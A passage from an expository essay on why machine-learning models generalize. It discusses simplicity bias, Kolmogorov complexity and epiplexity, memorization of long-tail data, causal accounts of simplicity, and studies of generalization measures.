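where K is the length of the compressed network in bits. This is the earlier guarantee for short codewords, adapted to hypotheses that make some training errors. With K = 2,000 and δ = 0.01, the term after the plus sign is 26 percentage points for 10,000 examples and 8 points for 100,000. On the tables, the resulting limits came close to the error that the networks actually made. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the networks' preference for low complexity explains their success on tables almost entirely.

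That conclusion is a little too strong. As with the earlier guarantee, the limit is low only if a hypothesis with a short codeword fits the data. The experimenters also forced the networks to be compressible by restricting how their weights could vary. The results show that short hypotheses fit these tables and that training can find them under this restriction, but not that ordinary training would choose equally short ones.

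A sceptic could also object that Goldblum and colleagues use a network to show that the labels are simple, and then explain the network's success by its preference for simple labels. Their result is sound evidence that the labels aren't random, since a network can't compress random labels and the total description length includes the size of the network. But the labels' simplicity and the network's match to them both come from the same observation, that a network of this kind can describe these labels briefly.

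Another limitation is that the test can show that labels are simple but not that they are complex. If a network fails to compress them, they may still follow a short rule that networks can't find. Goldblum and colleagues suspect that real data are much simpler than they can prove, because their compression is far from optimal. They may be right, but when networks fail on a natural data set, nobody can confirm that the data are complex, because no general method can prove that a long string is complex.

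They also tested whether one learner can replace several specialized ones. GoogLeNet is a small image network that does well on small data sets, and ViT is a larger one that does well on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. They took a weighted average of the two networks' outputs and penalized the weight on ViT, so that the combination would favour the smaller network unless the larger one fitted the data better by enough to outweigh the penalty.

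| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Both, with a preference for GoogLeNet | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The combination matched the better network on two data sets and fell three points short on the other. With a different large network, called Swin, the combination was also within half a point of the better network on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. This is good evidence that a flexible learner with a mild preference can handle both small and large data sets. All three data sets are collections of photographs, though, so the results provide little evidence about whether the same preference suits unrelated fields.

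### What language models expect

The 2024 experiments also covered two language models, GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-2 (2019), which assign probabilities to sequences. To test GPT-3, Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from formulas that combine 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it.

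GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probabilities to sequences as their complexity rose, much as Solomonoff's prior does. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, assigned simple sequences higher probabilities than the much smaller versions did. But GPT-3 learned from human writing, and people write simple sequences more often than complicated ones, so its bias toward simplicity might have come entirely from the data.

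To separate the two, the experimenters used GPT-2 models with random weights, which had learned nothing, to generate ten-bit sequences. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated, so 0000000000 scores 1 and 0101010101 scores 2. The untrained models generated individual simple sequences exponentially more often than individual complex ones. They also predicted the next bit of a simple sequence better than chance. By Wolpert's theorem, their average accuracy over all ten-bit sequences is still exactly one half.

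They then generated 100,000 sequences of 100 bits from each model. The average complexity was 98.36 for coin flips and 98.00 for the smallest untrained GPT-2. Larger untrained versions had almost the same average as the smallest. The difference from coin flips is small but, with so many sequences, statistically beyond doubt. As in the seven-switch experiments with widely spread weights, there are so many more complex outputs than simple ones that the complex ones dominate the average. After training, the averages were between 46 and 61, so training accounted for nearly all of the drop from the coin-flip average in these models.

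### Short programs that nobody can learn

Two members of that group have since questioned whether Kolmogorov complexity is the right measure. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that this measure ignores how long a program takes to run. A learner has limited time, so it may be unable to find a pattern even when the pattern has a short program.

Their clearest example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random key of, say, 256 bits into a million bits that look random. The sequence has low Kolmogorov complexity, since the key and a short program are enough to print it. But if secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe, no method that runs in a reasonable time can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. If a twenty-switch lamp followed such a sequence, Solomonoff's predictor would eventually learn it, but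 no practical learner would.

Finzi and colleagues replace Kolmogorov complexity with two quantities, which they define by applying the minimum description length principle only to programs that run within a time limit. The length of the chosen program is the data's "epiplexity", the structure that a learner with limited time can extract. The number of bits still needed to encode the data with that program measures what such a learner cannot predict. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a cryptographically secure pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity and is almost entirely unpredictable to any learner that runs in polynomial time.

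They also trained language models to predict the behaviour of cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each on or off, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify any of them. The models had to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps.

| Rule | Behaviour of the cells | Progress in training |
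|---|---|---|
| 15 | Regular and repetitive | Reached its best predictions quickly |
| 30 | Apparently random | Made no progress |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Kept improving with more computation |

The three programs that generated the data were equally short, so program length doesn't explain why the models learned one rule quickly and another not at all.

With Rule 54, the best hypothesis for a learner with limited computation can even be longer than the program that produced the data. Finzi and colleagues compared a model that had to predict the final row directly with one that could work through the rows in between. Given enough computation, the second model seems to have learned the short rule and applied it repeatedly. The first couldn't do that, and probably learned more and more facts about moving patterns and their collisions instead. A preference for the shortest program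 wouldn't have helped the first model, because it didn't have enough computation to run that program.

They applied the same measure to natural data. More than 99 per cent of the information in CIFAR-5M, a large set of small images, was unpredictable to their models, much of it in exact pixel values. Text contained the most learnable structure, followed by chess games, but in every case this structure was a tiny share of the total information. This is compatible with the 2024 results, which concerned labels given the inputs. The exact pixels of a photograph can be almost unpredictable even if a fairly short rule is enough to recognize that it shows a horse.

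### Laws of physics

In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) look to physics to explain why the rule for recognizing a horse should be short. There are 256^1,000,000 possible black-and-white photographs with a million pixels and 256 shades per pixel. An arbitrary rule for telling cats from dogs would need a separate probability for each photograph, which is far more numbers than there are atoms in the universe. Networks with a few million parameters can tell cats from dogs, so the rule can't be arbitrary.

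In "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?", Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick start with the probability of a picture given that it shows a cat, then use Bayes' rule to get the probability of "cat" given the picture. The first probability follows from a physical process that produces pictures of cats, and they expect it to inherit some properties of physical laws. If its logarithm is a polynomial in the pixel values, a small network can calculate it, because four units are enough to multiply two numbers to any desired accuracy.

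Three properties keep such a polynomial small. Low order means that each term multiplies only a few values. With at most two values per term, a picture of a million pixels still allows about 500 billion terms. Locality means that only nearby pixels interact. If each pixel interacts only with its immediate neighbours, about 4 million terms are left. Symmetry means that the same law applies everywhere in the picture, so all terms of one kind share a coefficient and only five numbers are left to learn.

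Real pictures of cats are much less simple than that, but the example shows how ordinary properties of physical laws can rule out almost all possible functions. These properties also explain the match between networks and data in more detail than Kolmogorov complexity does. Convolutional networks have locality and symmetry built in, so they are particularly suited to data with those properties.

The argument has two gaps. First, Lin and colleagues study whether a small network can represent a function, not whether training will find it. Second, simple laws can have unpredictable consequences. Rule 30, for example, is local, symmetric and simple, but a language model learned nothing from 48 steps of it. The argument also seems weaker for labels such as "spam", or whether a customer will repay a loan, which depend on human conventions and decisions far from any known law.

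### Many causes, few outcomes

A more general explanation applies to any process that turns many possible inputs into fewer outputs. In *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) derived the bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues later applied to random neural networks.

The bound holds because anyone who knows the process can run it on every input, count how often each output appears, and give the common outputs short codewords. An output that appears once in a thousand runs gets a codeword of about 10 bits, so its Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 10 bits plus the length of a description of the process. If the process has a short description, then every common output does too, so a complex output can't be common.

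They tested the bound on several scientific models. In one, strands of RNA 55 letters long fold into shapes. There are about 10³³ possible strands and about 10¹³ shapes, and fewer than 0.1 per cent of the shapes account for more than half of the strands. The common shapes were simple. The same pattern appeared in models of the body clock and plant growth, and in a model used in financial trading.

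The bound requires the process itself to be simple. One experiment multiplied strings of 32 bits by a fixed table of random numbers, each +1 or −1, and recorded only whether each result was negative. Some outputs were far more common than others, but the common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones, because the table contained so much arbitrary detail that it determined which outputs were common. When the table was instead built from a simple first row, with each later row shifted one place further, simple outputs were more common. The process must also have far more inputs than outputs, a large number of possible outputs and some nonlinearity, and it must not produce mostly pseudorandom results.

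Researchers have since reported the pattern in other systems, including protein structures, simple computing machines and deep neural networks (*Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*). But the bound limits only how common complex outputs can be, and many simple outputs are also rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* traces the rare simple outputs to unusually simple inputs, which are themselves uncommon. In 2018, Dingle and colleagues called it an open question how much of nature meets the conditions, and the later *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* says that which systems show the bias "has yet to be determined".

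The bound is also harder to apply to machine learning, because it explains why a shape or a curve might be simple, whereas a learner needs the rule connecting inputs to labels to be simple. To extend the explanation to such rules, we have to treat the rule itself as the output of some process. An electrician wiring lamps might be such a process, since many different plans and habits lead to a few standard circuits. That seems reasonable for lamps, but for most data sets nobody has described the process that produced the rule, so nobody can check whether it meets the bound's conditions.

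### Problems that people keep

People also choose which problems to give to machines. Few people publish data sets for predicting lottery numbers or recovering secret keys from encrypted messages, although success at either would be valuable. People will probably abandon a project if no method can predict its data. The remaining problems will suit existing learners better than a random sample of problems would, even if nature as a whole is not especially simple.

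Human categories may also help make real-world data simple. The labels in CIFAR-10 are words such as "horse" and "truck", which people can apply at a glance. A category that depended on the parity of the pixels would be useless to us, so we have no word for it. Human labels come from another learner, the brain, so their simplicity partly reflects what brains can learn.

Goldblum and colleagues come close to this explanation when they remark that it doesn't matter if learners fail on problems that nobody wants them to solve. That is reasonable practical advice, but learners also fail on some problems we do want to solve, and those rarely become benchmarks. Success on public data sets is therefore weak evidence of how common simple targets are among all the problems people would like to solve. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure their observations hold for every data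 set.

A match produced by selection is still real, but it could have arisen without any general simplicity in the world, and it might not extend to a new kind of problem. Physics, simple processes and selection could also all contribute to the match. Keinath-Esmail and Louis think that many practical problems involve highly structured data, which implies some form of Kolmogorov simplicity. But they find it "frustratingly unclear" which general properties make a class of hypotheses learnable.

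### The long tail of rare cases

Natural data also include many cases that no simple rule seems to cover. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, observes that a category such as "bird" contains many kinds of picture, showing different species from different angles and in different surroundings. A few kinds are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. A training set will therefore contain many kinds only once.

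Feldman shows that a learner can do better by remembering a single odd example than by dismissing it as noise, as a learner that prefers simplicity might. The example may belong to a kind that makes up about one case in n, where n is the size of the training set. More cases like it will then probably turn up, and remembering its label will help with them. Remembering an example that will never recur does almost no good, but the learner can't tell from one example which kind it has, so its best policy is to remember both.

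He measures memorization of an example's label as the probability that the learner labels the example correctly when the example is in its training data, minus that probability when the example is left out. The label counts as memorized if this difference is large, say more than 0.5.

His main theorem puts a price on refusing to memorize:

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples that the learner gets wrong).

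A one-off example is the only one of its kind in the training set. The factor τ is the average frequency of such kinds in the population, weighted toward kinds that are more likely to appear exactly once in the training set. τ depends on the distribution of frequencies and the size of the training set, not on the learner.

Feldman works through a case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent as the first, and so on. About 17 per cent of the examples are one-offs, and τ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common labels, a learner that guessed on the one-offs would get nine-tenths of them wrong, so its extra error would be about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points. The best possible error is about 15 per cent, so failing to memorize the one-offs would raise the error by nearly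 half.

This conflicts with the idea that a learner should always look for the shortest rule and ignore the exceptions. It doesn't conflict with the compression results, because a high rate of compression doesn't prove that a short rule exists. In Feldman's example, the same frequencies imply that about 12,700 of the 50,000 examples are the first of their kind. Suppose that no rule predicts the label of a new kind. Sending those labels in full takes about 42,000 bits, and the rest follow from them, whereas sending all 50,000 labels directly takes about 166,000 bits. The labels would compress to about a quarter of their size, even though the only way to learn them is to memorize them.

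Some evidence for the argument comes from differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any single example and so prevents memorization. Feldman cites results from 2017 in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2 to 98 per cent on handwritten digits, and from 92.8 to 82.7 per cent on photographed house numbers. Private training also adds noise, which could explain part of the loss. Feldman argues that compressing a network or penalizing its complexity lowers accuracy in a similar way, and that the loss can be greatest for groups that are rare in the data.

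The theorem is also conditional, because it assumes that the learner can't work out a rare kind's label from the other examples. The better a learner's simple rules are, the less often that will be true. Memorizing helps only if the learner applies the remembered label to similar cases, which is the similarity assumption Webb built into his decision trees. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes later mathematical support for the argument but says it is unclear how far these results extend to more typical data sets.

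Memorized cases might also combine with general rules. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that remembering rare examples can help a learner handle new combinations of rare features. If so, some exceptions that look separate may share a structure that a learner can use once it has memorized the parts.

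## If simplicity works only on simple data, is it still a cause of generalization?

On the conditional reading, a preference for simple hypotheses helps with simple targets and can hurt with others. People who accept this reading still disagree about whether simplicity causes generalization, partly because they have different standards for what counts as a cause.

### Causes that need a partner

On the interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward did much to develop, X causes Y if changing X alone would change Y under at least some background conditions. A spark counts as a cause of fire because adding one to a room with dry paper and oxygen would start a fire. It still counts as a cause even though the same spark would do nothing in a room full of nitrogen.

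The first record of the three-switch lamp has the same structure. Two rules fit the four recorded settings, and the table gives their accuracy on the four unseen ones.

| Rule the learner prefers | Lamp copies switch 1 | Lamp compares switches 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| "Copy switch 1" | 100% | 0% |
| "On when switches 2 and 3 differ" | 0% | 100% |

Changing the learner's preference changes its accuracy by 100 points in either column, so the preference is a cause of accuracy whichever way the electrician wired the lamp. Changing the wiring has just as large an effect, so the wiring is a cause too. We can't sensibly divide the credit between them, just as we can't say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

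If the two wirings are equally likely, changing the preference makes no difference on average. The no-free-lunch theorems can therefore be true even if simplicity is a cause, since large effects in opposite directions can average to zero.

A critic can reply that this standard counts too many things as causes. A preference for rules whose names come early in the alphabet would also be a cause of generalization whenever the target has such a name. On this view, a preference that works only when it matches the target explains nothing until someone explains the match. Wolpert's formula for expected error supports the critic, since it includes the agreement between hypotheses and probable targets but has no separate term for simplicity.

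Whether the objection succeeds depends on what needs explaining. If two networks train on the same photographs and one predicts better, the photographs can't account for the difference, but the networks' different biases toward simplicity might. If one network predicts well after training on correct labels and badly after training on random ones, the labels account for the difference. Neither explanation requires knowing why photographs are simple. But explaining why similar networks succeed on photographs, text and tables means explaining why their bias matches the data, which depends on the simplicity of the data as well as the bias.

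### Simplicity as a conditional cause

Ard Louis and his colleagues, who ran the seven-switch experiments, treat simplicity as a real cause of generalization that needs suitable data. Wilson (2025) takes a similar position in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. He recommends a "soft inductive bias", in which the learner can represent almost any function but prefers some to others.

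His main example is a polynomial with many terms, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² and so on, whose coefficients a learner chooses by minimizing

misfit to the data + Σ_j γ^j w_j², with γ greater than 1.

With γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty if it multiplies x, and 32,768 if it multiplies x¹⁵. The learner therefore relies on low powers unless the data require high ones. Wilson compared a penalized polynomial of order 15 with ordinary polynomials of orders 2 and 15, on three problems of varying complexity and with training sets of many sizes. The penalized polynomial matched or outperformed both throughout. A penalized polynomial of order 150 could also fit pure noise perfectly, much as AlexNet fitted random labels, so Wilson argues that the ability to fit noise is neither mysterious nor unique to neural networks.

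He also cites a method that varies how strictly a learner applies a preference. For molecules, whose properties don't change when they rotate, a soft preference for functions that ignore rotation worked as well as a strict requirement. When a symmetry was only approximate, or absent, the soft preference did much better because the learner could depart from it to fit the data. A soft preference that doesn't match the data therefore does less harm than a strict one, but it can still lead to poor generalization. The ReLU networks that failed on the faster remainder tasks also had only a soft preference, and they fitted their training data perfectly.

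Wilson calls a large hypothesis space with a preference for simple solutions "a provably useful recipe for good performance". The proof is the earlier guarantee for short codewords. He points out that one can calculate this guarantee with any prior, including one the learner doesn't use, though a badly chosen prior gives a loose limit on the error. Researchers have used such limits to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that training found a compressible hypothesis, but it doesn't show that a preference for simplicity caused training to find it, because a learner that reached the same hypothesis by luck would have the same guarantee.

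Like Goldblum and colleagues, Wilson answers the no-free-lunch theorems by arguing that neural networks match natural data. He thinks this match also explains why transformers, the design behind today's language models, have replaced specialized networks in one field after another.

### Simplicity as a stand-in

Simple hypotheses might instead predict well because of some other property they tend to have. Domingos proposes the number of hypotheses the learner tried. Another candidate is smoothness, the tendency to give similar inputs similar answers, which Webb built into his enlarged decision trees.

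Separating the effects of smoothness and short description length requires varying one while holding the other fixed. The remainder tasks come close to this, and on them the ReLU networks' accuracy followed the smoothness of the target, not the length of its program. The networks also had trouble with parity, which has a short program but is not smooth, when trained on small datasets. Smoothness is therefore a better candidate than description length for the cause of generalization in these networks.

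Part of the remaining disagreement is about terminology, since Teney and colleagues use rapid oscillation as a measure of complexity and so count smoothness as a kind of simplicity. Even if the cause is called smoothness, its benefit still depends on the target function, because a preference for smooth functions helps when the target is smooth.

The number of hypotheses tried is harder to set against simplicity, because a preference for simple functions can reduce it. Imagine a learner that samples random weights, as Chiang's group did, and stops at the first network that fits. Suppose someone decides in advance to try at most a million networks, and one of them fits 1,000 training labels. The random weights don't depend on the data, so these networks form a list fixed in advance, and the argument from counting bad rules applies. With 99 per cent confidence, the error is at most

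(ln 1,000,000 + ln 100) / 1,000 ≈ 1.8 per cent.

The guarantee comes from the small number of tries, as Domingos would say. But if random networks computed every function equally often, a random network would fit 1,000 yes-or-no labels only about once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tries. The search can end within a million tries only because random networks compute functions like the target more often than others. Here the preference for such functions leads to generalization by reducing the number of tries needed, so the two explanations are compatible.

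Domingos's factor is still the more general one, because it also covers short lists of convoluted rules. But the calculation doesn't carry over directly to gradient descent or C4.5.

### Plentiful good models as a common cause

Two things can also occur together because a third thing causes both. A barometer falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both, and moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather.

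Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) offer an explanation of this type in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*. They observe that the standard methods perform about equally well on many data sets. In these cases, the resulting models usually generalize, and a simpler model often does just as well. They suggest that all three happen because the data set allows many good models.

The Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose training error is within a chosen margin of the lowest. It is named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to this set. When the ratio is large, many different methods will produce a model in the set, and the set is likely to include a simple model.

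To estimate how likely a simple class is to contain an accurate model, Semenova and colleagues treat the simple models as a random sample from the complex class. If a share r of the complex class is accurate, the chance that none of N simple models is accurate is about (1 − r)^N. With 100,000 simple models, a share of only 0.0053 per cent is enough for a 99 per cent chance that at least one simple model is accurate and that the best simple model's training error is close to the true error of the best complex model. With 1,000 simple models, the share has to be 0.53 per cent. Because the simple class is small, its training errors are also a reliable guide to errors on new cases.

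They tested the idea on 38 data sets from the repository that Webb had used. They trained five kinds of model, including single decision trees, forests of trees and logistic regression, which draws a straight border between classes. They estimated the Rashomon ratio from 250,000 random decision trees of depth seven for each split of the data. Where the ratio was largest, the methods' training results were within about 5 percentage points of each other, and each method's test error was within about 5 points of its training error.

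But even the largest ratios were only around 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ per cent, partly because a full tree of depth seven has 128 leaves, and random answers at that many leaves almost never fit the data. With a ratio of 10⁻³⁷ per cent, a random sample would need about 5 × 10³⁹ simple models for the 99 per cent chance. If simple models did well on these data sets anyway, they must be far more common among the accurate models than a random sample would be. Semenova and colleagues call the random sample artificial, and in a later theorem they assume instead that every accurate complex model has a simple one close to it.

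That assumption matters even for the three-switch lamp. A rule counts as accurate here if it is right on at least six of the eight settings. However the lamp is wired, 37 of the 256 possible rules are accurate (one with no mistakes, 8 with one and 28 with two), so the Rashomon ratio is always about 14 per cent. If the lamp comes on when at least two switches are on, all three "copy one switch" rules are accurate. If it follows parity, each of them is right on only four settings, so none is accurate. The ratio is the same in both cases, but only the "at least two" target resembles the simple rules. The common-cause explanation therefore requires the target to resemble the simple rules, in addition to a large Rashomon ratio.

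If plentiful good models were the whole explanation, changing a learner's preference while keeping the data fixed would not change accuracy. But when Mingard and colleagues and Teney and colleagues changed the preference, accuracy changed. The explanation seems better suited to small tabular datasets on which every method does about equally well, such as those on which Holte's single-test rules were nearly as accurate as full decision trees.

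### Comparing thousands of trained networks

Another approach is to train many networks in different ways and see whether the simpler ones generalize better. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues did this for more than 40 measures of complexity in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They tried three values for each of seven training settings, such as the network's depth, its width and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations for CIFAR-10. With repeated runs and a second data set of photographed house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks.

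They trained each network to the same low training error so that differences in fit wouldn't explain the results. They then ranked the networks by each measure and by the generalization gap, which is test error minus training error. The rank correlation between the two orders is 1 if they agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other and 0 if they are unrelated. For a second score, they changed one setting at a time and averaged the correlations.

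| Measure | Correlation over all networks | Average with one setting changed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Spectral bound (based on how much each layer can magnify a signal) | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Path norm (combined strength of all routes through the network) | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| The true gap with a little random noise added | 0.714 | 0.487 |

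Networks with more weights tended to have smaller generalization gaps, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that small hypothesis classes explain their success. Lower values of the spectral bound provably give better guarantees, yet the bound ranked the networks largely backwards. Sharpness, which measures how easily small changes to the weights spoil the fit, did best. It is connected to description length because weights that tolerate changes need fewer digits to write down.

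Jiang and colleagues warn that a complexity measure can correlate with the generalization gap without affecting it, because a training setting might change both. They calculated that a measure that recorded only a network's depth and was otherwise random would have an overall correlation of 0.362, close to that of the path norm, but would score only 0.11 when one setting was changed at a time.

Jiang and colleagues therefore also adapted a test from an algorithm by Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl, who had called simplicity incidental in 1978. The test checks whether a measure still gives information about the generalization gap once the values of up to two training settings are known. The scaled sharpness measure scored 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly better than the score for the true gap with a larger amount of noise added. They describe their scoring as only a small step towards establishing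 causes. They couldn't hold all seven settings fixed at once, because nothing would then be left to vary.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objects to judging measures by their average performance. A theory that usually predicts the effect of depth correctly but sometimes gets it backwards is flawed, and an average hides where it fails. The paper tested 24 measures on pairs of networks that differed in one setting, with 1.6 million comparisons in all, and scored each measure by its worst case. For at least one change of setting, each measure predicted the wrong direction every time.

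Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, but many failed in most comparisons of depth. Width was difficult to study because it hardly affected generalization. Of 4,000 changes in width, only 328 changed it by more than the random variation between training runs.

A measure can predict generalization without causing it. A linear classifier multiplies the inputs by weights, adds the results and answers according to whether the total is positive. Weights of 1 and 2 therefore give the same answers as weights of 10 and 20. For a support vector machine, a method that seeks the widest gap between the classes, a valid upper limit on error grows with the size of the weights. The limit can be informative because training gives small weights when the classes are far apart. But scaling up all the weights after training raises the limit without changing any predictions. The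 size of the weights is an effect of the method and the data, and does not itself cause generalization.

Later work has strengthened these doubts. In *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained an image network on pictures of clothing, changing only the training method or the learning rate. Test error barely changed, but the path norm was around 100,000 with one common method and around 0.1 with another. It returned to 100,000 or more when they reduced the second method's learning rate tenfold. A quantity that can change a millionfold while accuracy stays about the same probably doesn't control accuracy. They also report that *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proved that no limit on error can be uniformly tight when networks have many more weights than they need.

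Another measure was less sensitive to training details, but it gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, even though the networks performed much worse on the photographs.

Zhang and Louis had more success with a limit on error based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels. It ranked the three data sets correctly and tracked the fall in error as the training sets grew. That probability is high when the functions that random weights tend to produce agree with the target, so the measure that did best here reflects this agreement more than simplicity. However, it ignores how training proceeds, so it can't explain why one training method works better than another, and the approximation they used can't reflect what a network learns about which features matter.

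All of these studies compare networks after training, which limits what they can show about simplicity. Jiang and colleagues used the same photographs for all 2,187 combinations, so they could not test whether a preference for simple functions helps only on some kinds of data. Nearly all of the networks probably had some of this preference already, and the comparisons were mostly between slightly different strengths of it. Experiments that change both the preference and the target give more direct evidence, though they use smaller problems.

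### Inferring that the next problem will be simple

Someone choosing a method for a new problem needs to know whether the problem's target is likely to be simple. Arguing that it probably is because past targets were mostly simple is circular. That argument relies on induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, and the preference for simplicity was supposed to help justify induction.

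Arguing that problems will stay simple because that is the simplest hypothesis that fits the record is circular, since it uses Occam's razor to defend Occam's razor. "Problems are simple until today and complex from tomorrow" fits the record equally well, and someone who preferred complex hypotheses could choose it because it is more complex. By the same logic, someone who always picked the method with the worst record could treat that policy's long history of failure as a reason to continue.

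The circularity is a problem for advice about future data, but it doesn't undermine the causal claim about the past. Simplicity could have caused models to generalize on past data even if it stops helping when the data changes.

Guarantees like the one Wilson uses also let researchers assume less. A researcher can check whether a short hypothesis fits the training data. If one does, the guarantee requires only that future cases come from the same source as that data. This is still an inductive assumption, and it fails when the source changes, as it did for the network that relied on digits in collages. But it is much narrower than assuming that the world is simple, and people often know something about the source. The broader assumption is needed mainly to decide which learner to try first, and data held back for testing can expose a bad choice.

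### When complex models serve science better

Scientists face the same choice when they build models by hand. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) argue that simplicity improves predictions when the simplifying assumptions are reliable and worsens them when the assumptions are wrong. Peter Grünwald, who defended minimum description length as a strategy for limited data, is a co-author.

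How simple a model should be depends on what scientists already know about the subject. For an untested drug, it is reasonable to start by assuming no effect, which is the simplest model. Aspirin has well-established effects on the body, so a model with several side effects is a better starting point.

They also distinguish two meanings of simplicity that scientists often confuse. A model can be simple because it has few components, such as causes or mechanisms, or because it could fit only a narrow range of results. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, has many components but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is complex in the first sense and simple in the second. The range of results matters more for accuracy than the number of components.

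Their examples of successful complex models include ones that predict protein shapes and ones that improve climate forecasts. A summary from the Santa Fe Institute, *A sharp look into Ockham’s razor* (2025), says that scientists who rely too much on simplicity make mistakes and miss opportunities. The protein models are weaker evidence against a preference for simple functions than they may seem, because they are neural networks. On Wilson's account, a network with a huge number of weights can still be biased towards simple functions, so we can't tell from its size which functions it favours.

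Dubova and colleagues don't recommend complexity as a new default. They say researchers in finance, engineering and computer science often rely on complex models and sometimes overlook simpler ones that would be more accurate.
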